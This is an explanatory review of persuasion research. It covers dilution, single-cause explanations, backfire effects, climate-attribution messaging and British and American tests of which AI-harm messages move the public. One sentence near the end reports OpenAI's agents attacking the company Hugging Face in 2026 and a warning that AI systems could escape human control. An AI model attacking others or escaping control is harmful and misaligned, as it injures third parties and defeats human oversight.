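Researchers disagree about why dilution occurs. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to the rules of conversation, under which listeners assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant. Readers who know that a leaflet has limited space may therefore take the vague complaint as the best the campaigner could find. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that extra details matter because they change how well a person fits a category, so details typical of the category can remove dilution or even reverse it.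 An additional harm that fits what readers already believe about AI might then strengthen the case, while one that seems out of place would weaken it.

### Noticing the sales pitch

The number of claims can also matter when all of them are positive. Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson (2014) showed people one to six positive claims about a subject such as a shampoo, a breakfast cereal or, as the naming consultant Prus (2014) noted, a politician. According to Priceonomics, the participants were university students who rated how convinced they were from 1 to 7. Some read claims about a cereal on its packaging, and others read the same claims in a neutral source such as a consumer magazine. Impressions peaked at three claims when the claims were meant to sell the product, but not when the source was neutral. In the Connecticut business association CBIA's article *In Marketing Three's a Charm*, Carlson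 explained that "consumers' awareness of persuasive intent will convert into skepticism", and that they then discount every claim, including the first three.

Three claims is unlikely to be a universal limit. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) reproduced the pattern only among consumers who were not forming mental images of the product. Shu and Carlson tested praise for a single product or person, whereas a campaigner lists accusations about different harms. Their more useful result for campaigners is that people tolerated a long list from a source with nothing to sell.

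*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposes that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics over their lives and use this knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. Consumers use it to judge the marketer as well as the product, so the model applies directly to trust in the messenger. Someone who sees a campaigner tie every week's news to AI may recognise a tactic and think less of the campaigner, whether or not this week's claim is true.

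The process resembles discounting. Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe academics who receive a bad review and decide the reviewer must be defending a rival theory. That motive gives them a second explanation for the criticism, so they have less reason to think their paper is bad. Likewise, a listener who believes a campaigner needs donations can explain the warning without assuming it is true.

AI companies have motives too, so a listener may distrust a campaigner's list of harms and still trust the campaigner more than a company that says its product did no harm. Friestad and Wright's model does not imply that people reject every persuader whose aim they can see, and a campaigner who openly admits an aim may seem fair. A campaigner may also gain and lose standing at once. An article from the Rotman School of Management describes the hypothesis that someone who offers nine arguments instead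 of three will seem both more expert and more biased, and that the two impressions will cancel out.

### The appeal of a single cause

People also like explanations in which one cause accounts for several effects. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007), students diagnosed an alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused one of them. Among students who did not know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the disease that caused both.

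That choice is sensible if all three diseases are equally rare, so the next experiment told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Even when the pair of diseases was ten times as likely as the single disease, 39% chose the single disease. Lombrozo calculated that the students as a group took account of the frequencies about as well as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would, but that they started out assuming the simpler explanation was roughly four times as likely as the complicated one. They therefore needed more evidence to give it up.

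In a further experiment, 108 students saw individual aliens with and without each disease instead of being given totals. In one version, the single disease was half as likely as the pair to be the explanation. Students who chose the single disease anyway estimated on average that 19% of the aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%. By analogy, people who accept AI as the explanation for several troubles might overestimate how widespread AI is.

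For an advocate, then, "AI is behind your job worries, your power bill and your daughter's unhappiness" has an advantage over three separate stories about interest rates, old power lines and school. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a later experiment with 544 adults, found the strongest preference for simplicity when people chose between one cause and two causes for two independent effects, which suggests that the advantage is greatest for messages like this one. The preference was modest when people were explaining a single effect, such as the layoffs at one company, and in a third kind of problem they preferred the more complex explanation.

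People may stop preferring a single cause when they are given good figures. When Lombrozo told students directly how many aliens had both of the other diseases, only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who had to work out the number themselves. An opponent may be able to weaken a claim that blames AI in the same way, by showing that the ordinary causes are common. The alien diseases were also unusually simple, because each always produced its symptoms and nothing else could. No speaker gave the students Treda's diagnosis, so the study didn't test whether they would distrust someone who blamed a single cause.

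Repetition also helps the advocate. In a 1977 study, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to judge general-knowledge statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students rated statements they had seen before as more likely to be true, even when the statements were false. Many experiments have since found the same tendency, called the illusory truth effect. It suggests that a campaigner who repeats a claim about power bills for months will make it more believable. In a list of different accusations, only the culprit is repeated. Trivia statements also usually come without an obvious advocate, unlike a campaigner's claims.

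Listing several harms can reach more people, but it also gives readers more claims to reject. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the public worry about jobs, 25% about power bills and 20% about teenagers' use of chatbots, and that these worries are independent. A message about all three addresses a concern held by 58% of people (1 − 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80), compared with 30% for a message about jobs alone. But if each claim strikes 20% of people as false, again independently, then 49% (1 − 0.80³) will reject at least one. Whether the longer list helps the advocate depends on whether readers care more about the concern they share or the claim they reject. Experiments that combine several AI harms in one message provide more direct evidence on this than arithmetic.

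### How often do messages reverse beliefs?

Most of the experiments behind these mechanisms concern products or private judgements about strangers, beads and aliens. Few resemble a political campaign, where listeners have loyalties and opponents reply. Research on belief reversal is closer to politics, and its early results were alarming.

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed mixed evidence about the death penalty to students who supported or opposed it. Both groups reported that their original views had become stronger. A common explanation is that people silently argue against evidence they dislike and end up with more reasons for their old opinion.

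Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave the idea its popular name, the backfire effect, in 2010. They showed undergraduates mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, and added a correction to some copies. According to Poynter (2016), conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe it did. The experiment had only 130 participants, and the reversal appeared in a subgroup.

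Larger studies have mostly failed to replicate the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested corrections of politicians' statements on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, and found that no correction reliably backfired. An earlier version, with 8,100 people and 36 issues, had found one backfire, on the same question about Iraqi weapons, but it disappeared when Wood and Porter worded the correction more simply. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers are not typical of the public.

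Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested a national US sample of 2,122 people in June 2016, about ten days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. After asking respondents whether they supported stricter gun laws, they randomly assigned them to see graphs suggesting that gun control reduced deaths and assaults, graphs suggesting the opposite, or no graphs. Neither supporters nor opponents moved away from the evidence they saw, even though backlash might have been expected so soon after the shooting.

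Guess and Coppock repeated the test on Mechanical Turk, with 1,169 people in the minimum wage study and 686 in the death penalty study, according to the corrected counts in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. They again found no reversal. Opponents of a higher minimum wage became more favourable to it after seeing information supporting it, and supporters became less favourable after seeing information against it.

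These experiments cannot rule out reversal, because a group's average can hide a few members who moved away from the evidence. Some reversals have also been found more than once. In one, a correction about vaccines lowered the intention to vaccinate among people already wary of them.

Tone may be one factor in whether an argument hardens the views it challenges. *Confronting Core Issues* used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's most deeply held positions. Views hardened only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. Campaigners therefore have more reason to fear hardening opponents' views by insulting them than by telling them something unwelcome about AI.

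These findings do not settle whether campaigners lose trust by making sweeping claims. That distrust is supposed to come from hearing the same cause blamed for many harms, but the corrections and graphs addressed one question at a time. The main results also did not concern the source. Guess and Coppock attributed their gun-control graphs to an invented academic article by "Kramer and Perry", whom respondents had no reason to know. They measured views on gun laws and their effects, so respondents could have accepted the graphs and still thought Kramer and Perry biased. An experiment on politicians who blamed wildfires on climate change is a closer comparison in one respect, because campaigners also address the same public repeatedly.

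## What happened when politicians and campaigners blamed disasters on climate change?

Politicians and campaigners have blamed fires, floods, heat waves and hurricanes on climate change for decades, and researchers have tested how the public responds. This is the closest parallel to blaming many harms on AI. The findings seem to conflict. In one large experiment, a sentence linking extreme weather to climate change made readers slightly more likely to believe in the link, with no sign of a backlash. In another, US Republicans thought less of a politician who made such a link and became less supportive of protection against future disasters.

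### When a politician makes the link

Hai and Perlman (2022) analysed US congressional press releases in *Extreme weather events and the politics of climate change attribution*. They found that politicians had become only slightly more willing to link disasters to climate change, even though the scientific evidence for the link had become stronger and politicians were under pressure to acknowledge it. Hai and Perlman suspected that politicians could lose popularity by making the link.

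In a survey experiment run in two waves, a representative sample of American adults read about the 2020 wildfires and a politician's statement about them. One version of the statement linked the fires to climate change, and the other did not mention climate change. Republicans who read the climate version rated the politician as less capable of dealing with weather-related disasters and were less supportive of efforts to protect against similar disasters in future.

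The lower rating is a loss of messenger trust, though voters can think a politician honest and still doubt that he or she will manage an evacuation well. The fall in support for protection is more worrying, because people who live near forests need firebreaks and escape routes whatever causes the fires. Neither result amounts to belief reversal, since Republicans could have given both answers without changing their minds about whether climate change makes fires worse. In a seminar at Princeton University, Perlman presented the findings as a trade-off in which officials who tell voters about climate change may find it harder to prepare for its effects.

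Some Republicans may have taken the words "climate change" as a sign that the speaker was a political opponent. Others may have thought that a politician who blamed a global problem was making excuses for a local failure. The difference matters for AI because a governor who blamed it for unemployment might also seem to be making excuses, while a campaign group would not, since people don't expect it to run an employment service.

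A politician who loses support among Republicans may not lose support overall, because that also depends on the other voters. Suppose mentioning climate change lowers a politician's average rating by 0.3 points among Republicans and raises it by 0.2 among Democrats. In a district with 60 Democrats for every 40 Republicans, the two effects cancel out, because 0.6 × 0.2 equals 0.4 × 0.3. With a larger share of Republicans, the politician's overall rating falls.

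In an earlier experiment, described in *Unintended Effects of Emphasizing the Role of Climate Change in Recent Natural Disasters*, Dixon, Bullock and Adams (2019) reported that Republicans were more resistant to a message about disasters when it stressed climate change.

Inside Climate News' *Elected Democrats Have Embraced 'Climate Hushing'* used an archive of congressional press releases to track how often Democrats mentioned climate change. Mentions peaked in November 2021, during a United Nations climate conference, and again in August 2022, when Congress passed a large package of clean-energy spending. Democrats have mentioned it much less since Donald Trump returned to office. The press releases don't show why. Democrats may fear how voters would react, or they may have other reasons, such as the number of other political fights they face.

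### When scientists make the link

Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in India, the United Kingdom and the United States, reported in *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather in India*. They surveyed 10,813 adults between April and June 2024 and randomly assigned them to six groups. The first group read about how fast cheetahs run. The second read a paragraph about the damage that heat waves and floods do, with no mention of climate change. The other four read the same paragraph with a final sentence in which scientists said that climate change had made heat waves, or floods, at least "3 times more likely" or "200% more likely" in 2023. The researchers meant the two figures to be equivalent, since tripling a number adds 200% to it.

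The table gives the largest effect of these four messages on each outcome, in standard deviations, compared with the text about cheetahs.

| Outcome | Messages that had an effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that climate change made extreme weather more likely | All four | 0.14 |
| Belief that climate change made extreme weather worse | All four | 0.16 |
| Worry about climate change | Three | 0.06 |
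| Support for government action on climate change | The two about heat waves | 0.03 |
| Clicking a link to learn more | None | None detected |

Before reading the messages, 65% of respondents believed that climate change had made extreme weather "a lot" or "extremely" more likely. The messages raised that share by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Some of the increase came from the paragraph about weather damage, which had an effect of 0.06 on its own. The sentence blaming climate change therefore added roughly 0.08 at most.

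The effects were smaller on questions about what anyone should do than on questions about the cause. An effect of 0.03 would shift answers to an evenly divided yes-or-no question by about 1.5 percentage points. When Thomas-Walters and colleagues planned the study, they set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest. The 0.03 effect had a p-value of 0.02, but it could easily be due to chance because they tested four messages on several outcomes. Only 3.2% of respondents clicked the link to learn more, and no message changed that rate. The researchers point out that they wrote the messages to explain a cause, without asking anyone to act.

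Responses differed by country. Belief in the link between climate change and disasters started at 82% in India, 59% in the UK and 55% in the US. Three of the four messages had no detectable effect on this belief in India, perhaps because it had little room to rise. The strongest messages had effects of 0.19 in the UK and 0.18 in the US. The increase in worry seemed to come mostly from Americans, while the increase in support for government action came entirely from the British.

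People who had doubted the link changed their views most. One of the heat-wave messages had an effect of 0.20 on people whose initial belief was low and 0.06 on those whose belief was high. Part of that gap may exist because people who had already chosen the top answer could not go any higher. Still, belief reversal would have produced the opposite pattern. Doubters in the United States are disproportionately Republican, so the result is also some evidence against belief reversal among Republicans, although it compares doubters with believers rather than one party with another.

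The finding most relevant to single-cause attribution is that respondents who read only that climate change had made floods more likely also became more convinced that it had made heat waves more likely, and vice versa. A message about floods had the largest effect of the four messages (0.18) on the belief that climate change had made heat waves worse. Readers evidently generalised from one harm to the other without a campaigner having to list both, although the paragraph above the added sentence helped by describing heat waves and floods together.

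The messages had less effect on people who often heard about extreme weather in the media. One of the heat-wave messages had an effect of 0.19 on people who rarely heard about it there and 0.09 on people who often did. Campaigners may therefore gain less each time they repeat a message, even if the audience never turns hostile.

Wording made little difference. In an earlier experiment with 3,902 American adults, some of the same researchers had found "400% more likely" slightly more persuasive than "5 times more likely", but the advantage did not recur in the three countries. The researchers concluded that communicators might do better to make sure people hear about the link than to keep refining the phrasing.

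### Leaving climate change out

A politician who wants to build flood defences can avoid mentioning climate change. To study whether this wins over Republicans, Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025) surveyed 1,516 of them in December 2024 for *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*. They asked about adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of a changing climate through measures such as stricter building codes, compulsory business insurance and household tax credits. They also asked about mitigation, which means reducing greenhouse gas emissions.

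One randomly chosen group answered questions about adapting to extreme weather. The other answered the same questions with an added phrase blaming the weather on human-caused climate change. Republicans favoured adaptation over mitigation in both groups, but the gap was wider when the questions didn't mention climate change. This pattern held for their beliefs and the policies they supported, but not for what they expected to do themselves. It was strongest among those who identified strongly with the party.

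However, respondents who gave lower support may have been rejecting the question's premise rather than changing their minds about flood defences. A Republican who thinks climate change is natural cannot easily endorse "adapting to weather caused by humans" without also accepting that humans caused it. The result still matters in practice, because a referendum or bill with climate change in its title might run into the same difficulty.

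Bayes and colleagues cite earlier work with similar findings. Chapman and Lickel (2016) found that people sceptical of climate change were more willing to donate in response to a famine when its description blamed a drought alone than when it said that climate change had caused the drought. Republicans were more supportive of adaptation policies when Carman and colleagues (2022) replaced "climate change" with "extreme weather" in survey questions. When questions don't mention climate change, Republicans even report doing more than Democrats to prepare for severe weather. The Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Greg Abbott of Texas have funded large projects to protect against flooding and storms without directly acknowledging a need to address climate change.

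Bayes and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to leaving out climate change. Voters who see a flood as ordinary bad weather may pay for a sea wall, but they have no reason to cut emissions. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, a 68-country study by Cologna and colleagues, found that people who blamed extreme weather on climate change were more supportive of climate policy. This is a correlation, and people who already favour climate policy may be quicker to blame climate change for a storm.

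### Which disasters people already blame on climate change

Speakers should lose less trust when their claims sound plausible, and the public finds some climate claims more plausible than others. In a September 2021 survey of US adults by Oregon State University researchers, respondents were fairly confident in linking wildfires and heat to climate change, but less confident about hurricanes, flooding and tornadoes. About 83% saw some link between climate change and extreme weather in general, and 17% saw none.

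This ranking partly matches the scientific one. In a 2016 report, the US National Academies expressed most confidence in attributing heat to climate change and very little in attributing the severe storms that produce tornadoes. They were more cautious than the public about wildfires, which also depend on how people manage forests and what starts the fires.

The National Academies' distinction seems to matter outside the laboratory. Boudet and colleagues (2020) examined 15 extreme weather events in the United States and found that people in the affected communities discussed climate change in just over half the cases. They were more likely to discuss it in Democratic-leaning communities and when scientists were more confident in attributing the event to climate change.

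Party also affects attribution. In *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, Democrats scored an average of 4.52 for how strongly they blamed extreme weather on climate change, and Republicans scored 3.94. People who blamed climate change more also paid more attention to information about carbon emissions, relative to financial information, when making choices. Actual exposure to extreme weather had no significant association with that attention. In the Oregon State survey, however, Republicans who reported being harmed by extreme weather were more likely than other Republicans to blame climate change.

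Disasters sometimes change political behaviour without any message from a campaigner. In *Wildfire exposure increases pro-environment voting within Democratic but not Republican areas*, Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger studied Californian votes on costly climate measures. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire, and the effect faded to almost nothing beyond 15 kilometres. The increase was concentrated in Democratic areas. *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, which used data from 2010 to 2014, found that exposure to a fire raised support for climate efforts for less than a year. Floods, hurricanes and severe storms had no significant effect.

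*Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) reviewed a wider set of studies and found little evidence that living through extreme weather makes people reason in a less partisan way. After one hurricane in North Carolina, directly affected Republicans moved closer to Democrats on average, but the most politically engaged Republicans became more sceptical of climate change.

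### Why the experiments disagree

Thomas-Walters and colleagues asked mainly about climate change, while Hai and Perlman asked Republicans what they thought of a politician, so both findings could be true of the same person. A Republican might become slightly more willing to believe that climate change worsens fires and still think that a politician who brings it up is the wrong person to deal with fires.

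The speakers also differed, since a politician always belongs to a political side, while "scientists say" does not identify anyone voters might support or oppose. In an experiment by Druckman and others, described in a 2026 review by Bayes and colleagues, Republicans rated the same argument about oil drilling as weaker when it came from Democrats than when it came from their own party. Democrats likewise rated arguments as weaker when they came from Republicans.

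Some people are suspicious of scientists too. In a study by Ma and colleagues (2019), Republicans and Independents who did not believe in climate change felt manipulated and pressured by a message about the scientific consensus. Other studies of consensus messages have had mixed results. Pasek (2018) found that 72% of strong Republicans recognised that scientists believed humans were causing climate change, but only 36% believed it themselves.

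Support for policy falls somewhere between belief and the view of the speaker, and the experiments asked about different policies. Thomas-Walters and colleagues asked about government action to address climate change, and a causal link between climate change and disasters is a direct argument for such action. Hai and Perlman asked about protection from disasters, which people can favour for other reasons, so mentioning climate change could gain less support and lose more.

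Better evidence linking a disaster to climate change doesn't seem to remove the penalty. Republicans rated a politician lower for blaming wildfires on climate change, even though the public finds wildfires among the easiest disasters to blame on it. Hai and Perlman's experiment did not include a politician who blamed a tornado, for which the evidence is weaker, so it can't show whether weaker evidence makes the penalty larger.

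### One disaster at a time

None of these experiments varied how many harms the speaker blamed on climate change. The politician in Hai and Perlman's experiment spoke about wildfires, each message in the three-country study blamed climate change for either heat waves or floods, and Bayes and colleagues changed only whether their questions named climate change as the cause. The experiments compared blaming climate change with not blaming it, so they cannot show what a speaker loses by blaming it for five harms rather than one.

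A direct test would have the same politician blame climate change for a wildfire in one version, and for a wildfire, a hurricane, a flood and an outbreak of tornadoes in another. Respondents would rate the politician's honesty as well as competence. The test would also need a third version in which the politician listed the same four disasters without blaming anything, because a longer list might itself raise concern or tire the reader.

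The spillover is indirect evidence of how such a test might turn out. If people who hear that climate change worsens floods already infer that it worsens heat waves, naming heat waves too may add little to their belief, and it would give a doubtful reader another claim to reject. But respondents who generalised from one harm to another may also find a long list natural, in which case the speaker would lose nothing by giving it.

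### From weather to AI

Heat waves and floods share a physical explanation, since warmer air makes heat more extreme and holds more moisture that can fall as rain. A reader who accepts that climate change contributes to one has good reason to accept that it contributes to the other. The harms blamed on AI, such as lost jobs, higher power bills and a teenager's distress, have much less in common. Knowing that a language model can write code, for example, doesn't help us judge whether a chatbot worsened someone's depression. Spillover may therefore be weaker between AI harms than between weather events, or people may generalise anyway because every accusation uses the word "AI".

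Climate communicators can also quote estimates of how much climate change affected a particular event. The Congressional Research Service's *Is That Climate Change?* explains to US legislators the established method behind these estimates. According to *Attributions for extreme weather events*, by John McClure and colleagues, scientists were saying by 1990 that greenhouse gases influenced extreme weather, but they could not yet estimate the effect on a particular storm or heat wave. Early studies that made such estimates covered the British floods of 2000 and the European heat wave of 2003. Campaigners who blame AI for a particular company's layoffs are closer to the position of climate campaigners in the 1990s, before these estimates were available.

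Using an established method does not protect researchers from suspicion either. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, published an article arguing that event attribution was shifting from "measured inquiry to a tool for persuasion". Its main example was World Weather Attribution, a group of scientists who often publish an analysis within days or weeks of a disaster, while the public is still paying attention. Thomas-Walters and colleagues had invited their respondents to visit this group's website. Researchers who rushed out estimates of AI's role in each month's layoffs could expect the same complaint, and they would have less science to support their reply.

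The Republican reaction is the hardest finding to apply to AI. American parties have disagreed about climate change for decades, so politicians who mention it also signal whose side they are on. Opinion on AI has not divided along party lines for nearly as long. If the penalty that Hai and Perlman found came from that signal, an AI campaigner might escape it for now but face it later if one party took up the cause. If the penalty arose because listeners suspected the speaker of making excuses, it could already apply to officials who blame AI for problems that voters expect them to solve.

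Bayes and colleagues' result may be more useful to advocates who want help for people who have lost their jobs than to those who want limits on AI development. Voters can support retraining or longer unemployment benefits without agreeing that AI took the jobs, just as Republicans can support stronger building codes without agreeing about greenhouse gases. But limits on AI development make sense only to people who think AI is part of the problem, so advocates of those limits cannot leave AI out of their message.

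## Which messages about AI risk raise concern, and which move people to act?

Advocates who want limits on AI development could open their messages with data centres, lost jobs, children's safety or human extinction. Two message tests, one in Britain and one in the United States, compared several of these openings. Extinction came last in both. Lost jobs came first in the American test but well below the top in the British one.

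### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a UK organisation that studies protest movements, applied for funding on Manifund, a website where donors choose charitable projects to support. The lab wrote that most people were worried about AI and wanted stronger regulation, but few were protesting or pressuring politicians. It called this a "mobilization gap". It proposed to show people messages about different harms, including job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk, and to see whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign group.

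A preregistered trial dated March 2026 included 3,467 British adults. The main results here are second-hand, from a summary on an online forum. Participants read about an AI harm, and researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On the trial's mobilisation index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

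The index scores rank the messages, but a campaigner can't use them to work out how many more signatures the best one would bring in. The extinction message's score of 14 would mean it had 14% of the environmental message's effect if zero on the index stood for people who had read nothing about AI. But the forum summary gives no formula, and researchers often build an index in another way. Suppose the lab measured five outcomes and, on each one, gave the weakest message 0 and the strongest 100. A message that came first on all five would average 100, and one that came last on four and scored 70 on the fifth would average 14. An outcome on which the messages differed by 2 percentage points would then count as much as one on which they differed by 30.

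The order of messages ranked next to each other may also be due to chance. The funding bid planned for eight groups. If the trial used eight, each group had about 430 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations between two messages. With a quarter of people signing the petition, that is a gap of about 8 percentage points.

The petition figure covers readers of all the messages, and some of them would have signed without reading one. To know how many signatures the messages produced, we would need the share who signed in a comparison group that read about something else. The figure does show that many people will take a small political step over AI when given the chance.

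Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act when the harm was already happening and when they were concerned for others, especially people they felt responsible for. These are correlations, because the researchers could assign people to texts but not to emotions. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may be both angrier and more willing to sign. The news also affected what people were angry about. More participants wrote about child safety in their own words during the week when coverage peaked of Grok, a chatbot that had been editing photographs to make people appear undressed.

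The lab's funders in the year before the bid included the Climate Emergency Fund, and a sceptic might suspect that this helps explain why environmental harm scored highest. Preregistration can't rule this out, because it doesn't ensure the team wrote equally good messages about every harm.

### The American ranking

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. None of the messages focused on environmental harm.

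Respondents each answered 15 questions in a format called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This forces people to choose between messages they might otherwise have all rated "quite persuasive". Each message appeared about 3,500 times. In the simplest form of scoring, a message that appeared 100 times, and that people picked as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 15 times, would score (40 − 15) / 100 = 0.25. A message picked equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

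Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children came next, and the three of them had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest overall.

A MaxDiff score only ranks the messages against each other, so one of the 18 would come top even if none of them moved people. The survey was meant to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but it didn't give anyone a petition to sign. It also had no control group that saw none of the messages.

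Three messages are a small sample of a theme. The low score for mental health came largely from one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme averaged zero. A badly written extinction message could have lowered that theme's score in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

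The claim in the paper's abstract that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is also slightly overstated. Existential risk ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and fifth in some other groups. Inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34, and weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

All four authors work in campaigning, communications or policy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want the public to demand regulation, including rules to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. They did have a professional interest in showing that the choice of message matters.

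### Why might extinction messages do badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three reasons, all taken from research on other subjects. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these reasons applies to messages about AI.

The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, developed in the 1980s, reminders of death make people anxious, and they respond by dismissing the reminder or holding more tightly to what they already believe. But when 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments in a project called Many Labs 4, they did not find the effect.

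The American ranking fits this explanation poorly as well. Children were one of the two strongest themes, even though focus-group participants repeatedly brought up the suicides of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are hard to read without thinking of death, did better than messages about inequality. If avoidance of death matters here, its effect must depend on who dies or how.

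The second proposed reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months will be 1,024 times as large after five years. Someone who assumes it grows by its starting size every six months will expect it to be only 11 times as large. Psychologists have found this error even in highly educated people, and it could make forecasts of rapidly improving AI sound like fantasy. But forecasts of mass unemployment also depend on rapid improvement, and jobs ranked first. A short message that AI could end humanity may not mention a rate of growth. A direct test would give two groups of readers the same extinction message, adding a clear explanation of doubling for only one group.

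The third reason is that people have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Jobs and children are closer to most people's lives than a superintelligent machine. But people aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, and many of them must be retired. Messages about children also ranked second among people who aren't parents. Concern for other people explains these results better than concern for oneself, and it was one of the predictors of action in the British trial.

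Nuclear war is hard to fit with any of the three explanations, because it was both deadly and outside most people's experience. Trippenbach and colleagues list *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, among the films that got the public's attention. They explain that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

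If they are right, messages about losing control of AI should work better as people hear about real incidents. Both message tests took place before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, warning that AI systems could escape human control. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* describes such fears as less remote than before. A ranking from October 2025 may therefore be out of date, particularly for extinction messages, and the tests would have to be repeated to find out.

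### Why do the rankings differ on jobs?

| Harm | British trial, score out of 100 | American test, place among six themes |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 100 | Not tested |
| Jobs | 58 | First |
| Children | Not tested separately | Second |
| Relationships | 38 | Not tested separately |
| Extinction | 14, the lowest | Last |

Part of the difference comes from which concerns the researchers chose to test. Clearer Thinking studied 16 concerns about AI in October 2025 and later listed the environment and the effects of data centres on local communities among those it had left out, although both had become more prominent during the study. The omission explains why the environment did not lead the American test, but adding the environment would not by itself have pushed jobs down to the middle of the list.

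Surveys suggest that the British worry about jobs too, so a lack of concern probably doesn't explain the difference. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 69% of workers were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses and 57% of the public expected widespread unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues think that inflation and the cost of living may have raised the American score for jobs, but Britons have faced rising prices too.

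Wording could matter more than country, because messages about AI and jobs can differ widely. In an 11-country survey from spring 2024, described by Social Europe, people received different scenarios for AI's effect on employment. Demand for strict regulation of AI at work was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI created new jobs alongside the losses. The scenario changed preferences across the political spectrum. A message that a town lost its call centre to AI may therefore get a different response from a message that AI will transform employment.

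The most important difference is probably the outcome each study measured. The Americans picked the message they found most compelling, whereas the British trial measured willingness to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. Someone who thinks that way could pick a message about jobs as the most compelling of four, and then retrain rather than sign a petition.

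People may also misjudge what will move them, so some researchers measure responses to real appeals instead of asking. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with the climate group Extinction Rebellion UK that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The researchers tested whether an urgent instruction or a polite request in advertisements led more people to engage with local climate events. A campaign that wants signatures should likewise count signatures, so the British result is the better guide for a petition, at least in Britain.

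Settling this would require a study that gives people in both countries the same texts, asks some of them to choose between the messages, and offers the others a petition. If the jobs message led when people chose between messages but lost that lead when they were offered a petition, and this happened in both countries, the type of response measured would explain the difference.

### Environmental messages in the United States

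*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how 2,142 Americans responded to messages about AI and the environment. Some respondents read that AI could save energy and speed up the move away from fossil fuels. Others read that AI's energy use rivalled that of whole nations, and a control group read neither. The experiment did not compare environmental harm with other harms.

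The second text could be accurate and still give an exaggerated impression. AI servers in the United States used roughly as much electricity in 2023 as New Zealand does in a year, but that was only around 1% of US electricity use.

Respondents answered most questions on scales from −100 to 100. The table gives the effect of the negative text compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Effect, in points |
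|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | −10.5 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −9.3 |
| Support for environmental regulation of AI companies | +5.4 |
| Preference for an ordinary thermostat over an AI one | None detected |

The text changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. The control group already leaned towards regulation, averaging about 42, but there was still plenty of room for a larger increase.

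The evidence for the effect on regulation is also fairly weak. Brodeur and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect, so they used a one-sided test, which counts only chance results in that direction. The p-value was 0.027, and a two-sided test would roughly double it to 0.054, just above the usual 5% threshold. One-sided tests are legitimate when researchers register the direction beforehand, but this result is not firm enough for campaigners to treat as settled.

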